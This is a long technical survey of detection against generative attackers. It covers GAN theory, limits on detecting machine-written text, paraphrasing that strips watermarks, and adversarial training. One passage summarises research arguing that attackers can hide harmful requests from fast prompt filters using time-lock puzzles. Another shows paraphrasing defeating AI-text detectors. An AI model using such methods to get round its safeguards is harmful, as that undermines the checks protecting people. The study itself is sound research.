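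Early in training, the generator's outputs are so poor that the discriminator confidently rejects them, and log(1 − D), which the generator is supposed to minimize, becomes nearly flat. If D is 0.01, a small rise in the discriminator's raw score changes log(1 − D) at a rate of only 0.01 but changes log D at a rate of 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended training the generator to raise log D instead, which has the same fixed point and gives a much stronger gradient. However, the convexity argument was made for the original objective.

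The paper's experiments did not test indistinguishability either. They fitted a smooth density to generated images and measured how probable it made real test images. GANs scored best of four methods on MNIST and second on a set of faces, but according to the paper, this measure works poorly for data with many dimensions. The paper therefore proves what the optimum is and that an idealised attacker converges to it. For actual attackers, the forecast has to rest on evidence that their output is getting closer to the genuine distribution.

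### Machine-written text

Language models make it more plausible that an attacker's output will become indistinguishable from genuine data. Learning to predict human text already makes a model's output more like human text, so nobody has to train it against a detector. Resembling human writing is also most of what someone needs from a generated essay they plan to pass off as their own.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a limit on all detectors. It measures the gap between human and machine text by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, TV is zero only when the distributions are equal. In the example, TV is 0.3, because an A makes up half of genuine messages and a fifth of the attacker's. With equal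 numbers of human and machine texts, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), which is 35% in the example. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives this formula from the overlap of the two distributions.

Being flagged is itself an event. So at any threshold, the share of machine texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Plotting the two shares against each other as the threshold varies gives the ROC curve. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 1/2 for guessing. The limit on the gap keeps the curve out of a triangle in the top left corner of the plot, with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

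AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At TV = 0.5 the best conceivable AUROC is 0.875. At TV = 0.1 it is 0.595, barely better than guessing.

The bound is often higher than any detector can achieve. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that a detector can reach it exactly, but only for specially built distributions, in which the machine sometimes writes things no person would and never writes what people write most often. For the three kinds of message, the bound is 0.755, while the best detector achieves 0.695.

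A school that wants few false accusations is worse off than the AUROC suggests. At a false positive rate of 1%, it can catch at most 11% of machine texts when TV is 0.1, and at most 51% when TV is 0.5. Catching 90% requires a TV of at least 0.89. Even then, most accusations may be false if cheating is rare. Schnell imagines a detector that correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine essays, used on 10,000 essays of which 100 are machine-written. It flags 95 machine-written essays and 495 human-written ones, so only 16% of its accusations are correct.

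All of this follows from the definition of TV, but the forecast also assumes that TV falls as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this premise intuitive but acknowledge that it is very hard to check, because nobody can estimate the true TV between distributions over whole texts from a finite sample. As evidence, they first used a toy language of three-word sequences, where they could compute TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with the kind of web text it had learned from. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and replaced each word or word fragment with its group label. TV again fell as the models grew.

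The GPT-2 result supports the premise only weakly. Replacing words with five group names discards nearly everything that distinguishes one text from another, and discarding information cannot raise TV. The measured distance is therefore a lower bound on the real distance, and it can fall while the real distance stays the same. The premise also concerns models that imitate a particular body of human text. A company that later trains its model for another purpose may move the model's output further from that text.

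An attacker can also try to make text pass as human-written after generating it. Sadasivan and colleagues ran machine-written news articles through a paraphrasing model up to five times. One detector they tested looks for a watermark, which makes a model favour words from a secret, changing list so that the detector can count them. At a 1% false positive rate, paraphrasing cut the share of watermarked texts caught from 99.3% to 9.7%. For a detector based on the probabilities a language model assigns to the text, AUROC fell from 96.5% to 25.2%.

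The second figure, an AUROC of 25.2%, is far worse than guessing, so reversing the detector's verdicts would give 74.8%. By the bound above, the TV between the paraphrased and human texts was still at least 0.29. The attack had moved the text away from the features the detector used without making it indistinguishable from human writing. The paraphrasing also lost some of the original content. Human raters rated 70% of one model's paraphrases highly for preserving content. In a sample from another model, a report about Ireland's under-19 women's football team had become one about Northern Ireland's by the third rewrite.

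Sadasivan and colleagues note that watermarks are an exception to the forecast, because they are designed to make machine text differ from human text, which keeps TV high. They help only while the mark survives. If a paraphraser rewrites text much as people would, either it removes the mark or the detector also flags a good deal of human writing.

Other researchers objected that TV is high even without a watermark. Language models choose words with a pseudorandom number generator, which expands a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. For any prompt, a model can produce only as many texts as there are seeds, and a person is very unlikely to write one of them. Sadasivan and colleagues accept this but reply that a detector would have to recognise the generator's output, which is computationally infeasible if the generator is good and the attacker picks the seed at random. The bound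 therefore holds, with a negligible correction, for any detector that runs in a reasonable time.

### Collecting more text

The bound applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, pointed out that a detector often has more to go on. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If one source wrote all n posts independently, the relevant distance is the one between whole collections of posts, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast:

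TV_n = 1 − exp(−n · I + o(n)).

Here I is the Chernoff information, which measures how quickly evidence builds up, and o(n) is a correction that matters less as n grows. The Chernoff information is positive whenever the two distributions differ.

Suppose, in the three-message example, that a sender's messages are either all genuine or all from the attacker. The best rule is to call the sender genuine if As outnumber Cs, and to toss a coin if they tie. If the attacker's mix stays the same, this rule is wrong 35% of the time with one message, 12% with ten and about 0.4% with fifty.

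Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of texts needed at the order of

(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − AUROC)).

Ignoring a constant factor, a detector reaches an AUROC of 0.9 with about 230 texts when the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human writing is 0.1, and with about 23,000 when TV is 0.01. An attacker who gets ten times closer to human writing can therefore publish about a hundred times as much before the detector reaches the same accuracy. The paper presents these figures as the number of texts required, but it is safer to read them as sufficient. For example, if a model writes something no person would write in one text out of ten and otherwise matches human writing, TV is also 0.1, but 22 texts give a 90% chance of catching it outright.

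Experiments on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs supported the theory by comparing human passages with machine-written continuations. Existing detectors improved from an AUROC of around 50% to 90% as they received more text. Paraphrasing reduced detection performance by about 15%, but longer passages still improved it. With a simple classifier based on word counts, using two passages instead of one raised AUROC from 73% to 97%.

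That last jump is surprisingly large. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves and a second passage doubled the evidence, AUROC would rise from 73% to about 81%. Because a passage can appear in many pairs, the same passages may have been used in both training and testing, which would inflate the result. The gains with length are more believable, but they are weak evidence about an attacker who has tried hard to imitate people.

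A 2023 survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, sided with Chakraborty and colleagues and called the earlier conclusion pessimistic because it ignored the number and length of texts. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that independent samples are often unavailable. A teacher can't ask a student for twenty more essays, the sentences within one essay depend on each other, and a person may edit some of a bot's posts.

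Chakraborty and colleagues also extend their result to dependent text. This version groups related sentences by topic and requires additional texts when the groups are larger or their members depend more strongly on one another. They conclude that detection remains possible for any TV above zero. But the additional number is divided by TV, so when TV is small and a document stays on one topic, the number of texts required can grow faster than the document. Their conclusion therefore holds only for text that keeps introducing new material.

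Human editing is easier to account for. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the argument to machine-generated texts in which a share α is human-like. The effective total variation distance shrinks from TV to (1 − α)TV, so if half of the text is human-like, the detector needs about four times as much text.

### Where the exchange stands in 2026

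Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the distributions move together. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence a detector can extract from whatever gap remains, and concede that detection gets harder as the gap narrows. Schnell adds that a longer text can never make the best detector worse, but need not drive the error to zero unless the additional text keeps revealing differences.

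Both results assume a single, known distribution of human writing, a problem that recent work emphasises more. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that human writing varies across people and that a detector has no access to the distribution for the person whose text it is classifying. Schnell likewise argues that human and machine writing are each a family of distributions. He cites a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of those essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. However, detectors that Jiang and colleagues built for one standardised exam separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers.

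Collecting more text does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose an honest sender in the three-message example writes A, B and C in the attacker's proportions. A detector that uses only the average genuine mix would misclassify that sender 65% of the time after one message and 99.6% after fifty.

The newest argument for the attacker, from Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, also starts from individual writers. They study an attacker who uses samples of human writing to guide repeated paraphrasing. At each step, the attacker picks a sentence at random and replaces it with another acceptable phrasing, chosen with probabilities tuned to the human samples. Under their assumptions, the distribution of the rewritten text approaches the human one exponentially fast. In the simplest case, where each sentence is phrased independently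 of the others and the attacker accepts every proposed rewrite, about 106 steps bring the distribution of a 20-sentence text within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the target.

The paper is purely theoretical, and its result depends heavily on its assumptions, as the results for GANs did. Every combination of phrasings must keep the meaning and quality of the original, and the order of the sentences never changes. In the main version, human writing on every topic must also fit a formula with a single adjustable number, which the attacker estimates from the samples. Ponde and colleagues give a second version without that formula, but its guarantee requires human samples in proportion to the number of possible texts. Three phrasings for each of 20 sentences give about 3.5 billion possible texts, and the samples must all be human answers to the same prompt.

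In the main version, the number of human samples the attacker needs to get within a given TV of the human distribution grows as 1/TV². Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the number of texts a detector needs to notice that gap grows at the same rate. If both rates are roughly right, an attacker who studies ten times as many human texts can publish about ten times as many texts before a detector has enough of them to notice the gap.

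## The case that a fooled detector proves little about the data

Sadasivan, Chakraborty and their colleagues analysed the best possible detector, which uses every difference between genuine and generated inputs. Real detectors have limited size and training data, so they can fail even when a large difference remains. One detector failed this way when paraphrasing pushed its AUROC far below the level of guessing. Sceptics conclude that when a generator fools a discriminator, the result is mostly evidence about the discriminator.

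Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) formalized this view in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. Under the GAN theorem, a generator that wins has copied the genuine distribution, but the theorem assumes that the discriminator can compute any function and knows both distributions exactly. Arora and colleagues studied what a win implies when the discriminator has p parameters and learns from m samples.

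### Distances that samples do not reveal

Nobody who trains a GAN sees the distributions themselves. A measure of distance is therefore useful only if its value on samples is close to its true value. Write μ and ν for two distributions, and μ̂ and ν̂ for the distributions that pick at random from a sample of each. Arora and colleagues say that a distance d generalises, with error ε, if

|d(μ̂, ν̂) − d(μ, ν)| ≤ ε

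with high probability.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence fails this test, and so does the Wasserstein distance, a popular alternative in GAN training. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) compares the two when one source always outputs 0 and another always outputs t. The Wasserstein distance is then t, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, its maximum, however small t is.

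Arora and colleagues' counterexample is an ordinary bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution μ in d dimensions, with variance 1/d in each coordinate, so that a typical point lies about 1 from the centre. They proved that if the sample size m grows only as a fixed power of d, then with high probability

JSD(μ, μ̂) = log 2 and W(μ, μ̂) ≥ 1.1.

The divergence is at its maximum because a fresh draw from μ has no chance of exactly matching a sampled point, so a discriminator that has memorised the sample is always right. Adding a little noise to the points barely lowers the divergence. The Wasserstein distance is large because points in many dimensions tend to be far apart. Two independent draws are typically about 1.4 apart, and in 1,000 dimensions the chance that they are within 1.1 of each other is below 1 in 10²³. Even with a million sampled points, almost every new draw is further than 1.1 from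 all of them.

Anyone who judged generators by the Wasserstein distance between samples would reject a perfect generator and accept one that had only memorised its training data. If a generator has learned the data distribution μ perfectly, the true distance is 0, but the distance between a sample of its output and a sample of genuine data is above 1. If it has only memorised its training data, the distance between samples is close to 0, but the true distance is above 1.

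### What a discriminator of limited size can measure

GAN training in practice uses a weaker measure, which Arora and colleagues named the neural net distance. Let F be the set of discriminators with a given design and p parameters, each giving scores between 0 and 1. Then

d_F(μ, ν) = max over D in F of | E_{x∼μ}[D(x)] − E_{x∼ν}[D(x)] |.

This is the largest gap in average score that any discriminator in F can produce. If F contained every possible scoring function, d_F would be the total variation distance, which was 0.3 for the attacker's original mix in the earlier example with messages of kinds A, B and C. But if the discriminators in F can only distinguish Bs from other messages, d_F is 0, because both streams contain the same share of Bs.

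The neural net distance does generalise. Suppose that changing a discriminator's parameters changes its scores by at most L times as much. Then there is a constant c such that, with

m ≥ c · p · log(Lp/ε) / ε²

samples from each distribution, the distance between the samples is within ε of the true distance, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). Apart from the logarithm, the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The dimension of the data does not appear in the bound.

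The proof starts from a single discriminator, whose average score on a large sample is close to its true average. There are infinitely many discriminators, but those with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so checking a finite grid of them is enough. The logarithm of the grid's size is roughly p · log(Lp/ε), and a sample of the stated size makes all the averages on the grid accurate at once.

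If the neural net distance is small in training, it is therefore also small between the underlying distributions. But as Zhao points out, it may be small either because the distributions are close or because the discriminators are too weak to detect the difference.

### Winning with a short list

The same bound shows that a generator can fool a discriminator by replaying a limited set of genuine items. If a random sample of genuine data contains about p/ε² items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the neural net distance between the sample and the full distribution is at most ε for discriminators with p parameters. A generator that only replays the sample therefore fools every such discriminator to within ε. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the sample has about 100 million items, far fewer than the number of possible photographs. More training examples would not help the discriminator,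 because it has too few parameters to record which items are in the sample.

Replaying genuine mail wouldn't help a spammer sell anything, so the result matters mainly for what people can infer when a generator fools a detector. The result doesn't require copying the training data, since the generator's list may contain none of the training items.

Arora and colleagues then proved that a finite mixture of generators can always win this way, whatever the genuine data look like. The number of generators needed is

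T = C · p · log(LL′p/ε) / ε²,

where C is a constant and L′ limits how fast scores change with the input. If the attacker picks one of these T generators at random for each output, no discriminator with p parameters can beat guessing by more than ε. The theorem assumes that for any given item, some generator produces almost exactly that item every time.

The proof uses an infinite mixture of generators that draws a genuine item at random and then runs the generator that produces it, which matches the genuine distribution as closely as desired. The same grid argument as before shows that replacing the infinite mixture with T generators drawn from it changes every discriminator's average score by at most ε. The resulting mixture can be just another short list, with one item per generator. A single network with one more layer and on the order of p² parameters, again ignoring logarithms, can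 imitate this mixture by using part of its random input to choose which generator to switch on.

The discriminator can do little better against this mixture than answer 1/2 every time. That is also its best answer to a perfect copy, so seeing it guess is consistent with either case. But these theorems show only that short-list solutions exist, not that real GANs end up with them.

### Counting distinct images

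Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used a test based on the birthday paradox to check whether trained GANs produce only a short list of images. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is better than even. Likewise, if a generator produces N distinct images with equal probability, a batch of M contains a repeat with probability of about 1 − exp(−M²/2N). When that probability is one half, N is about 0.72 M², which Arora and Zhang rounded up to M².

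A network with continuous random input is unlikely to produce exact repeats, so they looked for near-duplicates. For each batch, a program picked out the 20 most similar pairs, and a person inspected them. The table gives the batch sizes at which about half the batches contained a duplicate. The faces came from GANs trained on CelebA, which has just over 200,000 photographs, and the objects came from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10.

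| Generator | Images | Batch size | Estimated distinct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, a standard design | Faces | 400 | under 160,000 |
| Mixture of three DCGANs | Faces | 400 | under 160,000 |
| ALI, which also learns to map images back to noise | Faces | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Stacked GAN | Cars, or frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN | Birds, or ships | 500 | 250,000 |

The duplicates were new faces rather than copies of training images, but these GANs generated far fewer distinct faces than the variety of human faces would allow. In what they called a crude first test, Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. The estimated number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, which is broadly consistent with the short-list result.

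The estimates are rough in other ways too. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the birthday calculation assumes all images are equally likely. If one image made up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 would contain it at least twice about 61% of the time, even if no other image ever repeated. Arora and Zhang accept this but reply that such a generator has not learned the distribution either. The test also needs sharp images. On bedroom photographs, the result was inconclusive, and the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern. These corrupted images made up about 5% of the output.

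Later work found more variety in some GANs, but the problem remained. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used a face-recognition program instead of a human inspector and estimated about 60,000 distinct faces, three times the number of training images. A 2018 follow-up by Arora and others, summarised in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), proved that designs like ALI, which had looked promising because of its higher estimate, can also come close to the best possible training score while producing only a short list of images. All these counts come from image GANs of 2017 and 2018, so they are weak evidence of how varied the output of newer generators is.

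### Better discriminators

A larger discriminator is one possible remedy, but a large enough one can learn to label every training image correctly without learning anything about the distributions. This is possible because, as Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) point out in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, finite sets of genuine and generated images will have no image in common, even if the two distributions are identical. They estimate that a simple network needs at most hundreds of millions of parameters to separate real datasets this way, which is comparable to discriminators in use. They instead penalise steep changes in score between generated and genuine images, and report that this makes the output more varied.

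Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, proposed matching the discriminator to the generator instead. A discriminator doesn't have to detect every conceivable fake if it only ever faces fakes from one family of generators. For generators that are invertible neural networks, they designed discriminators with one extra layer for which

W² ≲ d_F ≲ W,

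where ≲ hides factors that grow polynomially with the size of the problem. If such discriminators find almost no difference, the Wasserstein distance must be small as well, and the generator can't have left out much of the genuine variety. They conjecture that the lack of variety in practice comes from imperfect training, since a well-trained discriminator can often still tell a GAN's output from real data.

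This result seriously qualifies the sceptics' case, because it shows that fooling the right discriminator can prove a great deal about the data. It does not contradict the short-list result, since an invertible network cannot simply output a memorised list. But the guarantee depends on knowing which family the generator belongs to. Someone training a GAN knows this because they choose both networks, whereas a mail provider cannot choose what the spammer uses.

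### Unequal computing power

Some differences between generated and real data are undetectable to any discriminator that runs in a reasonable time. Pseudorandom generators can create such differences. In a local pseudorandom generator, each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that if secure local pseudorandom generators exist, as many cryptographers believe, then small, shallow generator networks can fool every polynomial-size discriminator whose scores do not change too steeply, even though their output stays a fixed Wasserstein distance from the target. This holds for a wide range of target distributions. The discriminator may even be much larger than the generator, but it still fails because finding the seed would take too long.

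In their experiment, a generator turned 50 random bits into 200, computing each output bit from five seed bits. It can produce at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so a random string has at most a 1 in 2¹⁵⁰ chance of being one of them. The total variation distance between the generator's distribution and the uniform one is therefore almost 1. Yet discriminators with one to four hidden layers, trained by standard methods, could not distinguish the generator's strings from random ones. A program could do so by trying all 2⁵⁰ seeds, a search that a large computer could finish. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary discriminators are weak, while the theorem relies on seeds too long for anyone to search.

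Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary GAN training is unlikely to produce such a generator. They also show that the cryptographic assumption would be hard to remove, because an explicit generator that stretched its seed only slightly and provably fooled even fairly small, shallow networks would yield a breakthrough in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require.

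Cryptography can also favour the defender. Suppose the source of genuine items attaches a digital signature to each one, computed from the item with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature quickly with a matching public key, but forging one without the secret key is believed to be infeasible. A tiny discriminator that only checks signatures then beats a generator of any practical size, however realistic its output, because the generator cannot sign new items. The generator could replay signed items, so the short-list result still holds, and the defender would need dates or serial numbers to catch repeats. The scheme also fails if someone steals the key, and it rejects genuine items that nobody signed. In open systems such as email, a signature shows who sent a message but does not stop spammers from signing spam.

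The side with more computing power therefore does not always win. It depends on which side has to solve the hard problem.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, applied this kind of reasoning to prompt filters, which try to stop harmful requests before they reach a language model. They make three main assumptions:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model it protects and cannot look inside the model while in use.
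- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

Under these assumptions, they prove that for some models, no such filter works. An attacker can efficiently produce prompts that lead the model to harmful output but that the filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones. A related theorem covers filters on the model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. It assumes that neither the filter nor the model can directly check whether an answer is harmful.

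Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, that no method of building fast filters works for every possible model. They concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. Under the payload constraint, a disguised prompt is useful to an attacker only if the model recovers the hidden request and acts on it. The proof uses a model built to do this, and whether a given commercial model would do the same has to be tested. A person reading spam would not decode a hidden message, so the result does not carry over to mail filters.

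### Fooling the detector in use

Much of this does not matter to attackers, because they don't need to learn the distribution. A spammer wants a message to reach the inbox, so the only discriminator that matters is the spam filter in use. If that filter has p parameters, a small neural net distance is enough, even if the total variation distance is close to 1.

The sceptics' own sources give some support to the view that a generator can be useful without learning the distribution. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning the distribution may be too strict a goal, because output that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from the target should be good enough for people and for any practical use. Arora and colleagues similarly argue that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, images that fool such networks can look realistic to people even when the generator has not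 learned the distribution.

The reply applies to only one detector and one input at a time. The forecast that detection must become hopeless is true only if later filters fail too, and beating the current filter does not show that they will. The remaining difference can also expose an attacker who sends many inputs. Suppose someone gives each of 1,000 fake accounts a portrait from a generator like the DCGAN that Arora and Zhang tested. An even chance of a duplicate among 400 faces implies about 115,000 equally likely faces, so the chance of a near-duplicate among the 1,000 is about 99%. A platform that compared portraits across accounts would probably find a pair even if its detector passed every portrait individually, but this comparison would not catch someone with a single fake account.

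## The case that a classifier trained against attacks can hold

The GAN theorem assumes that the generator can produce any distribution, including an exact copy of genuine data. An attacker with a payload to deliver has fewer options. For example, a spammer who exactly copied genuine mail would sell nothing, because most of that mail contains no sales pitch. Defenders rely on such limits. If they can state in advance what an attacker can do, they can train a classifier against the worst of those attacks.

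### When some genuine messages cannot carry the payload

In the earlier example, genuine messages came in kinds A, B and C with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and every kind served the attacker equally well. Suppose now that A messages contain no links and that the attacker's message is useless without one. The attacker has to choose between B and C, and does best to copy the genuine proportions of those two, which gives a mix of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Any other split would make one of the two a stronger sign of an attack. The optimal scores are then

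D*(A) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1, D*(B) = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) = 1/3, D*(C) = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3.

Without the constraint, every score at the optimum was 1/2, so the discriminator could only guess. Now a B or a C is twice as likely to come from the attacker as from a genuine sender, if both send the same number of messages. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't fall below 0.216 nats, however long the attacker trains.

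A filter can therefore catch every attack, but only by flagging every B and C, which make up half of the genuine mail. If it flags fewer of them, the share of attacks it catches is still twice the share of genuine mail it loses, so with a false positive rate of 1% it catches 2% of attacks. In general, if a share s of genuine mail could carry the payload and the attacker plays this well, a filter with a false positive rate of α catches at most α/s of the attacks. To catch 90% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, s has to be about 1.1% or less. So the constraint gives a mail provider strong protection only if very little genuine mail could carry the payload.

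Watching a sender for longer helps. If messages are independent, the chance that an honest sender's first seven messages include no A is 1 in 128. A provider that blocked every sender with no A in their first seven messages would stop all attackers who send only useful messages, but fewer than 1% of honest senders. However, an attacker can match the genuine mix exactly by sending one harmless A for every message that carries the payload. The mix then no longer exposes them, though their useful output is halved.

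Benfield and colleagues, whose phishing example appeared earlier, build a training method on the same idea. They point out that a perfect copy of legitimate data is what the designer of a GAN wants, whereas a spam email identical to a legitimate one has lost its message. A defender who trains against a perfect copyist is therefore too pessimistic, and the resulting classifier does worse on real spam. In their model the defender picks the classifier's weights w first, and the attacker then alters a set of messages X:

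min_w max_{X ∈ S(w)} F(w, X).

F is the classifier's loss on ordinary training data plus its loss on the attacker's messages. S(w) contains the attacker's best responses to w among messages whose similarity to the originals is at least δ. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the "max" selects the one that hurts the defender most.

A classifier trained against a restricted attacker was tested on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006 and on a large collection of genuine and fake Amazon reviews. For each collection, it was trained on the earliest 2,000 items and tested separately on each later year, so it faced spam newer than anything in its training data. It beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both collections. Its advantage over a model trained against an unrestricted attacker was smaller, and the comparison used the best settings for each test year, which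 a defender would not know in advance. A fairer test fixed the settings and started training from 100 random points. The restricted model's results varied much less, so a defender would need far fewer attempts to find a good classifier.

The value of δ is harder to interpret. The loosest limit they tried, 0.9, gave the worst median results, and they used the tightest, 0.999, for the consistency test. Yet the reworded phishing message in their example had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, so the tightest limit would have ruled it out. The example used a smaller numerical representation of the text, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The tightest limit also kept the classifier closest to plain logistic regression, so it may work partly by restraining the training rather than by describing what spammers do.

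### Training against the worst allowed change

Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put in its standard form in 2017, has the same order of moves. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

θ stands for the classifier's parameters, D for the distribution of images x with labels y, and L for the loss. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, and δ, which earlier stood for a similarity threshold, is now a change to an image. Their S contains every change that alters each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. For each image, the "max" finds the change that raises the loss most, and the "min" adjusts the classifier to reduce the average of those worst losses.

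This objective gives the defender a stronger kind of guarantee than a list of attacks that failed. If L is the usual log loss and its worst value for an image is below log 2, or about 0.69, then the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 1/2 after every change in S. This guarantee doesn't depend on who looks for the change, which algorithm they use or how much they know about the classifier. Unlike in the GAN game, the defender commits first and the attacker responds, so a classifier that does well under this objective doesn't rely on secrecy.

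For a classifier that adds up weights, the "max" has an exact solution. In the earlier three-feature example, no attack could lower the score by more than 0.7, so an input that scored 0.8 would be safe. For a neural network, solving the "max" exactly takes too much computation to be practical, so training usually approximates it with ten steps of projected gradient descent on every image. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each training step then takes about nine times as much computation. The approximation also weakens the guarantee, since a better search might find a more damaging change.

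Defenders therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after a strong attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8/255, its top entry is the largest model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which labels 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still ranks that model first. Under the same attacks, Mądry and colleagues' network labels 44.04% of images correctly, and an ordinarily trained network 0%.

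These figures are upper bounds, because a stronger attack can only lower them. The leaderboard's second entry is the leading model with an added component that suppresses small variations inside the network. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record, but an attack designed for that component cut the figure to 73.10%. Another entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when it was attacked with images prepared against the model it was built on.

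### What robustness costs, and where it may stop

Robust classifiers make more mistakes than ordinary ones when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with ordinary models. On unaltered images, the robust models averaged 87.49%, about 12 points below the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. Part of that gap exists because some robust models use older or smaller designs. For the 41 models whose exact architecture has a known accuracy under ordinary training, the average loss was 7.9 points. The ten most robust models came closer to the best ordinary model but were still 5.85 points below it. The loss is larger on harder tasks. On ImageNet, with a limit half as large on how much an attack can change the image, 30 robust models averaged 73.12% on unaltered images and 46.69% under attack.

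Whether robust training is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered images depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that attacks always fool the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, that the leading robust model performs as it does on the leaderboard, and that all errors are equally harmful. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. Compared with the leaderboard's own ordinary model, which gets 94.78% of unaltered images right, the threshold is about 1.5%. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably choose an ordinary model, unless a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

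Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images each and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. The value of E depends on the quality of the artificial images. Even with perfect ones, they estimate, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best model, trained on 300 million artificial images, used a little over 10²¹. A formula fitted at one scale may well fail at a scale hundreds of millions of times larger, so the plateau is a rough guess, but it does suggest that nobody will reach 90% just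 by spending more on the same method.

They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked test images no longer fit their original labels. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one altered picture of a horse. Those attacks had broken the payload constraint. They still count as successes under the standard threat model, which limits only the size of a change and so allows the same kind of overly powerful attacker that Benfield and colleagues described. If the estimate is right, a classifier with human judgement could score at most about 90%, and the leading model is about 16 points short of that, rather than 26 points short of 100%. The human study was small, though, and its attacks targeted the network, so attacks aimed at people might fool them more often.

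All ten top entries on the leaderboard depend on artificial images in this way, either directly or through a model they build on. Better generators have so far helped these defenders a good deal.

### Adversarial example games

Adversarial training also has an equilibrium theory of its own, which leads to quite different conclusions from the theory of GANs. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, study an attacker who can't query the target at all. The attacker knows only what class F of classifiers the target belongs to, such as networks of a certain design, and has data similar to the target's training data. They therefore train a generator g against a stand-in classifier f from the same class:

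max_g min_f E[ ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ], with d(g(x, y, z), x) ≤ ε.

The generator takes a genuine input x, its label y and random noise z, and returns an altered input within distance ε of x. The loss ℓ is high when the classifier f gives the altered input the wrong label.

In a GAN, the generator's opponent is trained to distinguish generated inputs from genuine ones. Here f receives only altered inputs and is trained to recover their original labels, so making the inputs look genuine does not help the generator. Its best output is the set of altered inputs on which the best classifier in F has the highest average loss, rather than a copy of the data. Enlarging F cannot raise that loss. When Bose and colleagues tried this on two interlocking crescents of points, the best attack against classifiers with straight boundaries shifted each crescent as a whole, while the best attack against those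 with curved boundaries pushed the tips together.

They prove that the "max" and the "min" can change places, so that neither side loses by committing first, under four conditions:

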